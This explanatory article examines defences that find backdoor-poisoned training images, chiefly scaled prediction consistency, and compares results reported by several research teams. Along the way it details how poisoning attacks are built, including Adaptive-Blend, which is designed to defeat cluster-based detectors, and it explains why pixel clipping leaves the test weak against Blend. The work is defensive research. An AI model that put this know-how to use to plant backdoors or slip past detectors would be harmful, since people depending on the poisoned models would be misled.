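# Finding backdoor-poisoned training examples by scaled prediction consistency: the methods and their limits

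## Poisoned training sets and the defender's problem

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model behaves normally except when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model give the output the attacker wants. Most research on backdoor attacks concerns image classifiers. An attacker may not need access to the model, because people who train classifiers seldom collect and label every image themselves. They take images from the web, data vendors or volunteers, and any of these sources can contain deliberately altered images.

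Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated the attack in *BadNets*. They planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign recogniser so that a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made it classify stop signs as speed-limit signs about 90% of the time. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on held-out pictures would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

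The attacker in that experiment ran the training, as a dishonest cloud provider might. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few examples, as one corrupt member of a data-collection team could. Adding around 50 poisoned examples to some 600,000 clean ones gave a success rate above 90% on a face recogniser. Methods for finding poisoned training examples assume this weaker attacker, who controls some of the data and nothing else.

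### One image, from trigger to activation

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. To poison it, an attacker might paste a 5 × 5 block of coloured pixels over the bottom-right corner of a frog photograph and change the label from "frog" to "automobile", the target label. The attacker then puts this poisoned example back in the training set and does the same with some images of ships, dogs and horses.

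The victim trains a classifier in the usual way, adjusting its parameters to reduce the average error over all the examples. Thousands of untouched frogs carry the label "frog", so a frog's shape doesn't help the model learn to label the doctored frog "automobile". The patch helps a great deal because it always appears with that label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) state in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the poisoned pictures must be hard to classify without the trigger, or the model will probably ignore it. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the same patch to a picture of a ship, and the model labels it "automobile".

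A backdoor attack can succeed with very few poisoned examples. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned examples. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the model gave the attacker's intended output on 99.9% of triggered test images (the attack success rate).

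The notation here follows Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*. Let $\mathcal{D}=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$ be the clean training set. The attacker picks a subset $\mathcal{D}_m$, leaves the remainder $\mathcal{D}_n$ alone, and replaces the chosen examples with

$$\mathcal{D}_b=\{(G(x),\,y_t) : (x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_m\},$$

where $G$ adds the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label. The defender receives the suspect dataset $\mathcal{D}_p=\mathcal{D}_b\cup\mathcal{D}_n$, with no marks to tell the two parts from each other. The poisoning rate is $\gamma=|\mathcal{D}_m|/|\mathcal{D}|$. The 150 examples above make $\gamma$ about 0.3%, whereas many detection experiments use 10%, or 5,000 images of CIFAR-10.

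For a patch or an overlay, $G$ has a simple form:

$$G(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t.$$

Here $t$ is the trigger image, $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Setting $m$ to 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere pastes an opaque patch, and setting it to 0.2 everywhere lays a faint copy of the trigger over the whole image.

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three types of attack by how they assign labels. All-to-one attacks use a single target label, all-to-all attacks move every class $y$ to the next class $y+1$, and untargeted attacks assign random labels. Most detection work focuses on all-to-one attacks.

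### The triggers that recur

BadNets uses an opaque patch as its trigger. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image into the whole picture. Pal and colleagues use a mix of 80% original image and 20% random pattern.

Both attacks leave visibly wrong labels, such as "automobile" on a picture of a frog, which anyone who opens the file can notice. Turner and colleagues trained a rudimentary classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a set in which 100 of 50,000 examples were poisoned. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 images whose labels fitted worst. Clean-label attacks avoid wrong labels by adding triggers only to images that already belong to the target class. The naive version hardly works, because the model can easily recognise an automobile without relying on the patch. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% attack success. The label-consistent attack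 therefore distorts each target-class image slightly before adding the patch, enough to make its real content hard to classify while a person still sees an automobile. TUAP, another clean-label attack, uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint noise pattern that misleads a classifier on many different images. The version that Pal and colleagues test adds a patch on top of the noise.

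*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image along a smooth field of small displacements, without adding any content. Human testers misjudged 28% of the images they saw, compared with less than 8% for each of four older triggers. The original attack also requires control over training, so that the network can be trained on randomly warped images with correct labels. Without that step, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp, and an existing defence could expose it. Pal and colleagues poison only the data and leave the training objective unchanged, so the WaNet in their experiments differs from the original attack and may be easier to defend against.

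ISSBA uses a neural encoder to hide a short text string in each picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), who introduced the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argue that earlier defences worked mostly because every poisoned picture carried the same trigger. The encoder's noise is invisible and differs from image to image, so the poisoned pictures no longer share a trigger.

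The trigger in DFST is a style, such as the light of a sunrise, which an image-translation network applies to the whole picture. Cheng, Liu and colleagues designed the attack, in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), so that the backdoor would depend on deep features of the network rather than shallow ones such as a patch of colour. Adaptive-Blend is a version of Blend that Qi and colleagues modified to defeat a particular kind of detector, and its construction makes sense only once the reader knows how that detector works.

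### Three different tasks

Work on backdoor defence mixes up tasks in which the defender has different things to work with. In one task, the defender is given a trained network and wants to know whether it has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse is the classic method for this. As Nguyen and Tran describe it, the method computes, for every label, a patch that would make the model assign that label to images, and flags the model as a whole if one label needs an abnormally small patch.

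Another task is to screen inputs at deployment, when the defender must decide whether an incoming image carries a trigger. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a firewall, and its defender can only query someone else's model and see the predicted labels. STRIP, an earlier screening method, superimposes other images on the incoming one and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

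The third task, finding poisoned examples in a training set, comes before there is any model to deploy. The defender holds the whole labelled collection and wants a list of the examples that carry the trigger. Hou and colleagues call this dataset purification. It stops the backdoor at its source and lets the defender trace bad examples to whoever supplied them. Their two other strategies are training in a way that suppresses the poison and repairing a model afterwards. Picking out some examples that are surely clean is an easier task. Pal and colleagues give the example of a set with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, where a defender trying to select a tenth of the clean images will make far fewer mistakes than one trying to select a tenth of the poisoned ones.

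The pixel-scaling test of Guo and colleagues was built for the firewall and later applied to training sets, where it may not work as well. Inputs that reach the firewall carry the trigger at the strength the attacker chooses for the final attack, but poisoned training examples may carry a weaker version, as they do in Adaptive-Blend.

### Using a model without trusting it

To find the poisoned examples, the defender usually begins by training a classifier on the entire suspect dataset. Hou and colleagues assume that the attacker can poison the data freely but cannot interfere with training, while the defender controls training but knows nothing about the attack. The defender presumes that the resulting classifier, the scoring model, has a backdoor, and uses it only to look for poison, never deploying it. The defender perturbs either the training examples or the model's parameters and looks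 for examples on which the model's output changes differently from the rest.

The defender distrusts the scoring model's predictions but needs the model to have learned the backdoor, because otherwise there is no odd behaviour to find. Pal and colleagues allow the defender to train any model on the suspect data. In their experiments they leave out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, because it can lower the attack success rate. A lower rate would be welcome in a model meant for customers, but in a scoring model it means weaker evidence of poisoning.

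### Measuring a detector

Detectors of this kind score every training example and flag those whose scores fall beyond some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned examples flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean examples flagged.

Suppose a detector scores the eight images in a suspect dataset, giving higher scores to more suspicious images. The three poisoned images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The five clean ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three poisoned images and one of the five clean ones, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 67% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags all three poisoned images and leaves the FPR at 20%.

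AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. The eight images form 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one poisoned and one clean image, and the poisoned image scores higher in 13 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means that clean examples tend to look more suspicious than poisoned ones.

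AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it can make them look more effective than they are in practice. A defender has to choose the threshold without knowing which images are poisoned, so a score that ranks examples well may still be hard to use. Clean examples also outnumber poisoned ones, often by a wide margin, so even a modest FPR means that many clean images are flagged.

### No clean data, no hand-set threshold

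Pal and colleagues propose two conditions that a practical detector should meet. The first is that it should need no clean data beyond the suspect dataset itself. Many detectors fail this condition. STRIP sets its threshold by looking at how clean images behave, and the classifier that Turner and colleagues used to rank mislabelled pictures relied on 1,024 trusted examples. Pal and colleagues illustrate how hard clean data can be to get with research on autism in which parents film their children at home and upload the videos. To guarantee clean footage, somebody would have to supervise the filming, which might change how the children behave, and families might not consent. They add that companies often expect their suppliers to take care of security and may be reluctant to collect clean data, though these companies could still collect it. A stronger argument is that a defender who tries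 to assemble a clean sample by looking through the suspect images will pass many WaNet or ISSBA pictures as clean, because their triggers are hard to see.

The second condition is that the user should not have to set the threshold by hand. The right threshold depends on the poisoning rate, the type of attack and the dataset, and the defender knows only the dataset. Some methods require an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples and flag one and a half times that many. A cautiously high guess then flags a lot of clean data, and a low guess leaves poison behind. A method can still use a threshold and meet this condition, as long as the threshold comes with the method and stays the same for every attack.

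Pal and colleagues' method meets both conditions, and none of the twelve earlier methods they list does. But they chose the conditions themselves, so the comparison is better read as a description of a hard and realistic case than as a ranking of the methods. A defender who has a few hundred trustworthy images has no reason not to use them.

### How detectors based on clusters lost their footing

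The earlier detectors used the scoring model's latent representations. An image's latent representation is the long list of numbers that a classifier computes for it just before the last layer. Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and co-workers described in 2018, splits the representations of all examples with the same label into two clusters. In the target class, the smaller cluster should be the poison. Spectral signatures, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry proposed in the same year, uses the top singular vector of the representations, roughly the direction in which they vary most. It scores each example by how far its representation extends along that direction and removes the highest scorers.

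Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters in the representation space, while every other class forms a single cluster. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption and suggest two reasons why it might hold. To make the model classify a frog as an automobile, the trigger has to outweigh all the frog features in the image, so the model may learn a very strong signal for the trigger, which moves the representation away from those of real automobiles. Alternatively, the model may learn recognising objects and spotting the trigger as two unrelated tasks, and so need not represent them alike.

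Defenses based on this assumption had worked well. When Qi and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned examples, SPECTRE, a refined method of the same family, removed at least 96% of the poison from each of six established attacks, along with 0.2% of the clean data. The older methods were less consistent. Activation clustering found all of the BadNets examples but none of the Blend or ISSBA ones, and spectral signatures found 98% for BadNets and 54% for Blend.

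Qi and colleagues then built an attack that targets the assumption using only poisoned data. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over a set of training images, gives half of them the target label, and leaves the other half with their true labels. The dataset might then contain a frog with the overlay labelled "frog" and a horse with the overlay labelled "automobile". The model cannot fit both using the overlay alone. It has to use the content of the image as well, and the representations of poisoned and clean examples overlap.

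This also weakens the backdoor. To recover some of its strength, the attacker trains with a reduced trigger and attacks with the full one. Each training image gets a random half of the overlay's sixteen pieces at 15% opacity, and the final attack uses all sixteen at 20%. The random choice also makes the poisoned images less likely to cluster together, because they contain different pieces. A related attack, Adaptive-Patch, uses the same method with patches.

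Against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, activation clustering found none of the poisoned examples carrying the target label. Spectral signatures found 13% and 10% of them, respectively, and SPECTRE found 7% and 0%. Qi and colleagues also report that the attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned examples. Even with 150, a linear boundary fitted with knowledge of which examples were poisoned still showed a difference between poisoned and clean examples. Separation therefore remains common, and a large amount of poison will probably cause it, but defenders can no longer assume it, especially when there are few poisoned examples.

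Pal and colleagues say they started from scaled prediction consistency, a test Guo and colleagues had introduced for screening inputs, partly because it doesn't depend on latent separability. The test multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, without using the model's representations.

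## The pixel-scaling test

The test grew out of a 2021 observation by Yiming Li and co-workers, who were studying backdoors triggered by physical objects. They reported that raising a trigger's pixel values did not weaken the attack and sometimes strengthened it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is and so cannot brighten it alone. Guo and colleagues therefore brightened the whole image to see whether the model's prediction would change.

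Guo and colleagues ran the first experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier. One backdoored model had learned a BadNets patch, a 4 × 4 square of random pixel values, and another had learned ISSBA's hidden text string. Both models' training data contained enough poison for an attack success rate of at least 99%. The researchers multiplied all the pixel values of clean and triggered test images by increasing factors and tracked each model's average confidence, the probability it gave to the label it had predicted for the original image.

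Under the backdoored models, confidence fell for clean images as the factor grew but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. Under a model trained without poison, it fell for both. The stability therefore appears only when the model has learned the trigger, and can't be explained by triggered images being easier to classify when they are bright. Guo and colleagues named the effect scaled prediction consistency and supported it with a theorem for the case where poisoned examples are nearly as numerous as clean ones.

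### From confidence to a score

A firewall's defender sees only labels, so the score counts agreements between labels and does not use confidence. Let $C(x)$ be the label that the model predicts for image $x$, and let $S$ be a set of multipliers. The scaled prediction consistency (SPC) of the image is

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they differ. Guo and colleagues use $S=\{3,5,7,9,11\}$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and any product above 1 becomes 1. The label that came with the image plays no part in the formula, which compares the model's predictions only with each other.

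These multipliers change an image drastically. A dark green pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.15, a brighter green. At 5, the green value reaches the maximum of 1, and at 11 the pixel is (1, 1, 0.55), a pale yellow. A pixel whose three values all exceed one third turns white at the first multiplier, 3. At the last, 11, every value above about 0.09 reaches the maximum, so most of an ordinary photograph is lost.

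Suppose a model with the target label "automobile" receives a clean picture of a ship and a picture of a frog with the trigger patch in one corner of the image. The model might predict the following labels, which are invented for illustration.

| Image | Original | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ship | ship | ship | airplane | airplane | bird | airplane | 1/5 = 0.2 |
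| Frog with patch | automobile | automobile | automobile | automobile | automobile | airplane | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The defender picks a threshold $T$ and flags the image if its SPC is greater than $T$. With $T=0.5$, the test flags the frog and passes the ship. Five multipliers allow only six possible scores, so every threshold from 0.4 up to just below 0.6 flags the same images, those for which at least three of the five labels agree with the original. Images can also tie because there are so few scores. If a clean image keeps its label at all five multipliers, no threshold can separate it from a poisoned image that does the same.

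Guo and colleagues leave the choice of $T$ to the defender and report AUROC. They found that accuracy improved as they extended the range of multipliers and, in most settings, levelled off by 11. A defender can send the brightened copies through the model in one batch, and Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of roughly 5% compared with ordinary prediction.

### Correcting for differences between classes

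Clean images of some classes keep their labels under scaling much more often than clean images of others, so the plain test tends to flag images from those classes by mistake. Guo and colleagues propose a second version for defenders who have some clean images of every class. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clean images' SPC scores within each class, then adjusts an incoming image's score using the values for its predicted class.

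The usual way to do this is to standardise, which means computing $(\mathrm{SPC}-\mu)/\sigma$. The paper prints a different formula:

$$\mathrm{NSPC}(x)=\mathrm{SPC}(x)-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The two can give very different results. Suppose an image has an SPC of 0.8, and clean images of its predicted class have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Standardising gives 2, while the printed formula gives −1.2. If the class instead had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.8 would be far more unusual, and standardising gives 14. The printed formula still gives −1.2, because the ratio of mean to standard deviation is the same.

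It is unclear from the paper's text which calculation produced the results. A missing pair of brackets would be the simplest explanation for the printed formula. But Guo and colleagues also write that they automatically balance the formula's two terms to bring them to the same level, without describing how. That remark makes more sense for the formula as printed than for ordinary standardisation.

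The correction made little difference. With 100 clean images per class, the average AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. For Tiny ImageNet, 20,000 clean images is a lot to collect for a gain of 0.004. Even that gain may not come from the correction alone, since Guo and colleagues trained the attacked models for this version differently, adding a little poison aimed at labels other than the main target.

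### Six attacks on two datasets

The main tests used six attacks: BadNets, the label-consistent attack, TUAP, WaNet, ISSBA and PhysicalBA, which allows the trigger's position and appearance to differ between training and use. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5–10% of the training data and used data augmentation only for PhysicalBA. Attack success rates were above 97% on all the attacked models. The detector then had to separate triggered test images from clean ones. Guo and colleagues also included copies of both with slight random noise, so that no detector could be tuned too closely to the test set.

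The table gives the AUROC of the version that needs no clean data, along with the results of two further experiments. In one, Guo and colleagues replaced the ResNet with VGG-19, an older network design. In the other, they replaced the scaling with random noise of increasing strength.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | CIFAR-10, noise instead of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
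| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.858 | 0.698 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.497 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.421 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.724 |

DeepSweep, the best of the four other screening methods, had an average AUROC of 0.802 on CIFAR-10 and 0.799 on Tiny ImageNet. SPC's lead came mainly from its results against WaNet and ISSBA. STRIP did slightly better than SPC against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with 0.989, but was near chance against WaNet (0.475) and ISSBA (0.498). When Guo and colleagues varied the trigger size for BadNets and PhysicalBA on Tiny ImageNet, SPC's AUROC stayed above 0.93, even with large patches.

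The noise experiment is the most informative of the set because it tests whether multiplication matters or whether any disturbance would work. For BadNets and PhysicalBA, whose triggers are patches, noise works about as well as scaling. For WaNet and ISSBA, which alter the whole image faintly, the detector scores at chance or below with noise and above 0.9 with scaling. The evidence for multiplying pixels therefore comes largely from these two attacks. Guo and colleagues guess that features tied to faint triggers covering the whole image are less robust to noise, but say they have no theory for the difference.

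The score's performance on the same attack and dataset can vary widely between networks. On Tiny ImageNet, the only dataset with VGG-19 results, switching to VGG-19 lowered the average AUROC by less than 0.04, but the AUROC for ISSBA fell from 0.948 to 0.767 and the AUROC for TUAP rose from 0.763 to 0.858.

All of these figures come from the firewall task, with test images that the model had never seen. A defender cleaning a training set scores images that the model has already learned, and its predictions on clean images may well change less under scaling when it has trained on them. The poisoned images can also differ between the two tasks in more than the strength of the trigger. At deployment, an attacker can put the label-consistent patch on a ship so that the model classifies it as an automobile, whereas in the training set the patch is on distorted pictures of real automobiles. The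 average of 0.928 therefore does not estimate how well SPC finds poisoned training examples.

### What other teams measured

Two later papers compared their own methods against SPC. Pal and colleagues used it for the training-set task. They trained ResNet-18 on the suspect dataset without augmentation, scored the training images with the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12, and averaged three runs. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, kept to the firewall task. They also trained ResNet-18, but with random flips and crops, and ran the class-corrected version of the test from the public code collection backdoor-toolbox. Both teams poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 for the results below.

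| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Guo and colleagues, test images | Hou and colleagues, test images | Pal and colleagues, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.969 | not tested |
| TUAP | 0.816 | not tested | 0.813 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | not tested |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Blend | not tested | 0.644 | 0.503 |

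Hou and colleagues reproduced the original paper's figures to within 0.01 on four of the five attacks that both papers tested. (The average printed for SPC in their main CIFAR-10 table is 0.731, but the seven figures in that row average 0.874.) Pal and colleagues also came close to the original figures on TUAP and the label-consistent attack, even though they scored training images. The original results therefore seem reliable for most of the attacks they cover. The problems are with WaNet, on which both later teams found a much weaker signal, and with Blend, which the original paper did not test.

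Several differences in set-up could be behind the WaNet gap. The change from test images to training images doesn't explain it by itself, because Hou and colleagues scored test images and got the lowest figure of the three, while Pal and colleagues obtained 0.991 for WaNet on training images from Tiny ImageNet. Pal and colleagues left out augmentation, as Guo and colleagues did, so augmentation doesn't explain the gap by itself either. The poisoning rate doesn't either, because the AUROC for WaNet stayed between 0.67 and 0.77 when Hou and colleagues varied the rate from 2% to 10%.

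The choice of network is a more likely explanation for the gap. Both later teams used ResNet-18, whereas Guo and colleagues used ResNet-34 for the discovery experiment and most of their supplementary tests, and describe the network in their main comparison only as a ResNet. Pal and colleagues also tested SPC against BadNets with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. SPC's AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.905 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.979 to 0.904 on Tiny ImageNet. Changes of that size, and the larger ones with VGG-19, could account for much of the gap. But for this to explain the results of Hou and colleagues, the switch to ResNet-18 must have hurt detection of WaNet without affecting detection of BadNets, PhysicalBA, ISSBA and the label-consistent attack.

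A difference that affects only WaNet would fit the pattern better, and the teams may have run different versions of the attack. Hou and colleagues class WaNet among the attacks that control training, which is how its inventors designed it. Pal and colleagues poisoned only the data. Guo and colleagues implemented it with a toolbox called BackdoorBox and don't say whether they included the extra training step. This seems the most likely source of the disagreement, but it can't fully explain it, because the two later teams used different versions and both got low figures. None of the three teams varied one factor at a time, so the cause is still uncertain.

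Reported results for SPC against WaNet also differ on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, SPC detects WaNet well: Guo and colleagues report 0.943, and Pal and colleagues report 0.991. Hou and colleagues report 0.563 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but this may be a copying error, because both of their SPC figures for WaNet on that dataset match STRIP's in the same table to three decimals.

The Blend result is easier to interpret because the test did poorly on Blend in every set-up. Pal and colleagues measured 0.712 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.632 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and Hou and colleagues measured 0.531 on their own subset. The original average of 0.928 therefore partly reflects the choice of attacks. Blend is one of the oldest and simplest triggers, and an attacker who knew of the test would have an obvious reason to use it.

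Hou and colleagues also counted false alarms separately for the target class. SPC wrongly flagged 73% of clean images in the target class and 29% of those in other classes under BadNets, and 94% and 21% under ISSBA. The version they ran included the class correction, which is meant to even out such differences.

For BadNets, the gap between 0.832 and the two higher figures may come from the move to training images, but chance in training also plays a part. When Pal and colleagues flagged every training image with an SPC above 0.5, they caught 57% of the BadNets poison on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points over the three runs. A defender who trains one scoring model could therefore find most of the poison or little of it. The same threshold flagged 19% of the clean images. At those average rates, the test would flag about 2,850 poisoned images and 8,500 clean ones in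 a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 poisoned examples. For Blend, the test caught 13% of the poison and flagged 18% of the clean data, so a poisoned image was less likely to be flagged than a clean one.

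## Why predictions survive scaling, and when they do not

Scaled prediction consistency detects images with a BadNets patch or a hidden ISSBA string fairly well, but does badly on Blend, a much cruder trigger than ISSBA. Guo and colleagues use a theorem to explain why a model keeps predicting the same label for a triggered image as its pixels get brighter. The theorem leaves out clipping, which sets every scaled pixel value above 1 to 1 and causes much of the poor performance on Blend.

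### A proof for a simplified network

Deep networks are hard to analyse, so Guo and colleagues reason about a simpler model. They draw on the theory of the neural tangent kernel, in which very wide networks behave approximately like kernel regression, a method that predicts an input's label from its similarity to each training example. They measure similarity with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

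$$K(u,v)=e^{-a\lVert u-v\rVert^2},\qquad a>0,$$

which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels move apart. The constant $a$ sets how quickly it falls.

In this model, the score of a label is the share of the total similarity that comes from training examples with that label. Suppose an incoming picture has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two poisoned examples labelled "automobile", 0.4 to a clean frog and 0.3 to a clean ship. The score for "automobile" is then 1.1/1.8, or 0.61. With $N_b$ clean examples $x_i$ and $N_p$ poisoned examples $x'_j$, the score of the target label for an input $u$ is

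$$\phi_t(u)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y_t}K(u,x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}K(u,x'_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}K(u,x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}K(u,x'_j)}.$$

Theorem 1 states that as $N_p$ approaches $N_b$, the model assigns the target label to $n\cdot x'$ for every multiplier $n\ge 1$, where $x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$ is a triggered image with mask $m$ and trigger $t$.

The proof first drops the clean examples of the target class from the numerator, which can only lower the score. The reduced score exceeds one half whenever the input's total similarity to the poisoned examples is greater than its total similarity to the clean ones, and in that case no other label can have a higher score.

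Guo and colleagues then set $N_p=N_b$ and pair each clean example $x_i$ with its own triggered copy $x'_i$. It is now enough to show that the scaled image $n\cdot x'$ lies closer to the triggered copy than to the clean original. With an opaque patch, the two differ only in the pixels under the patch, so all the others cancel. If $\delta=t-x_i$ is the difference between trigger and clean image at a pixel, then

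$$\lVert n x'-x_i\rVert^2-\lVert n x'-x'_i\rVert^2=\sum_{\text{trigger pixels}}\left[\delta^2+2(n-1)\,\delta\,t\right].$$

A positive sum favours the target label. At $n=1$ the second term disappears and the sum of squares cannot be negative, so an unscaled triggered image gets the target label. For larger multipliers, the second term can have either sign. Guo and colleagues assume that $\delta t$ averages out to about zero, which leaves the positive sum of squares and completes the proof.

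### Checking the inequality on a single pixel

If a trigger pixel of 0.3 covers a clean pixel of 0.8 and scaling multiplies the image by 3, then $\delta=-0.5$, the bracket is $0.25-0.60=-0.35$, and the inequality reverses. Scaling moves the trigger pixel to 0.9, which is 0.1 from the clean value and 0.6 from the trigger's original value. At this pixel, the brightened image is closer to a clean example than to a poisoned one.

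Other combinations behave differently at the same multiplier:

| Trigger pixel | Clean pixel | Trigger pixel after ×3, without clipping | $\delta^2$ | $2(n-1)\delta t$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The total is negative only when the trigger pixel is darker than the clean pixel and scaling raises it past the midpoint between their original values. A trigger pixel brighter than the clean pixel always supports the proof, and so does a completely black one, because multiplication leaves it at 0.

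A few pixels can contribute negative terms as long as the sum over the patch stays positive, which the averaging assumption is meant to guarantee. This assumption is harder to satisfy as the multiplier grows, because the factor $2(n-1)$ rises from 4 at a multiplier of 3 to 20 at 11. Consider a uniform grey patch of value 0.3 on images whose pixels average 0.5. The average of $\delta t$ is −0.06, which contributes −1.2 per pixel at a multiplier of 11, while $\delta^2$ can never exceed 0.49. The inequality therefore fails for this patch. Guo and colleagues' BadNets patch has random pixel values. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\delta t$ averages about +0.08 on the same images, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

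The assumption about the amount of poison is further from practice. The theorem assumes 50% poison, but Guo and colleagues trained their attacked models with 5–10%. At 10% there are nine clean examples for every poisoned one, so the similarity to a triggered copy must be roughly nine times the similarity to a clean original. The sum over the trigger pixels must then exceed $\ln 9/a$, or about $2.2/a$, whereas the theorem requires only that it exceed zero. This condition is hard to check because a trained network has no obvious value of $a$. Guo and colleagues also say that the theorem describes a network that overfits its poisoned examples (learns them too closely). Overfitting is not part of the proof, though it is a reasonable guess about real networks.

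The kernel model also approximates a network only loosely. The proof uses a generic kernel and a plain weighted average, whereas neural tangent kernel theory derives the kernel from the network's architecture, and its predictions account for how similar the training examples are to each other.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only part of what the test depends on. It applies only to a fixed trigger mixed into the image with a mask, which excludes WaNet's warps and ISSBA's image-specific noise, although ISSBA was one of the two attacks in the experiment that revealed the effect. It also doesn't cover clean images. A detector works only if their predicted labels change under scaling, and Guo and colleagues rely on measurements to show that they do. The theorem supports the claim that a strong, well-learned trigger can remain the closest match for an image after brightening,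 but it gives no reason to expect this for every trigger or multiplier.

Hou and colleagues, in *IBD-PSC*, instead studied a real network with a BadNets backdoor. They compared the features in its last hidden layer before and after pixel scaling, using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The features of clean images moved further than those of triggered images. This fits the idea behind the theorem, but the plot is only rough evidence because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully.

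### What clipping does to a trigger

Without clipping, multiplication would preserve an image's relative contrasts, since every pixel would grow by the same factor. Clipping destroys these contrasts, starting with the brightest pixels. In the Blend attack as Pal and colleagues run it, for example, a poisoned image is 80% original image and 20% trigger. Where the original pixel is 0.6, a fully light part of the trigger (value 1) gives $0.48+0.20=0.68$ and a fully dark part (value 0) gives 0.48. The model can recognise the pattern because of this difference of 0.20.

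Doubling turns 0.68 into 1.36, which clipping reduces to 1.00, and turns 0.48 into 0.96, so the difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04. Tripling takes both values above 1, so clipping makes them equal.

A dark pixel of 0.1 starts with the same difference of 0.20, between 0.28 and 0.08, but its contrast grows at first.

| Multiplier | Pixel 0.6: light | Pixel 0.6: dark | Difference | Pixel 0.1: light | Pixel 0.1: dark | Difference |
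|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

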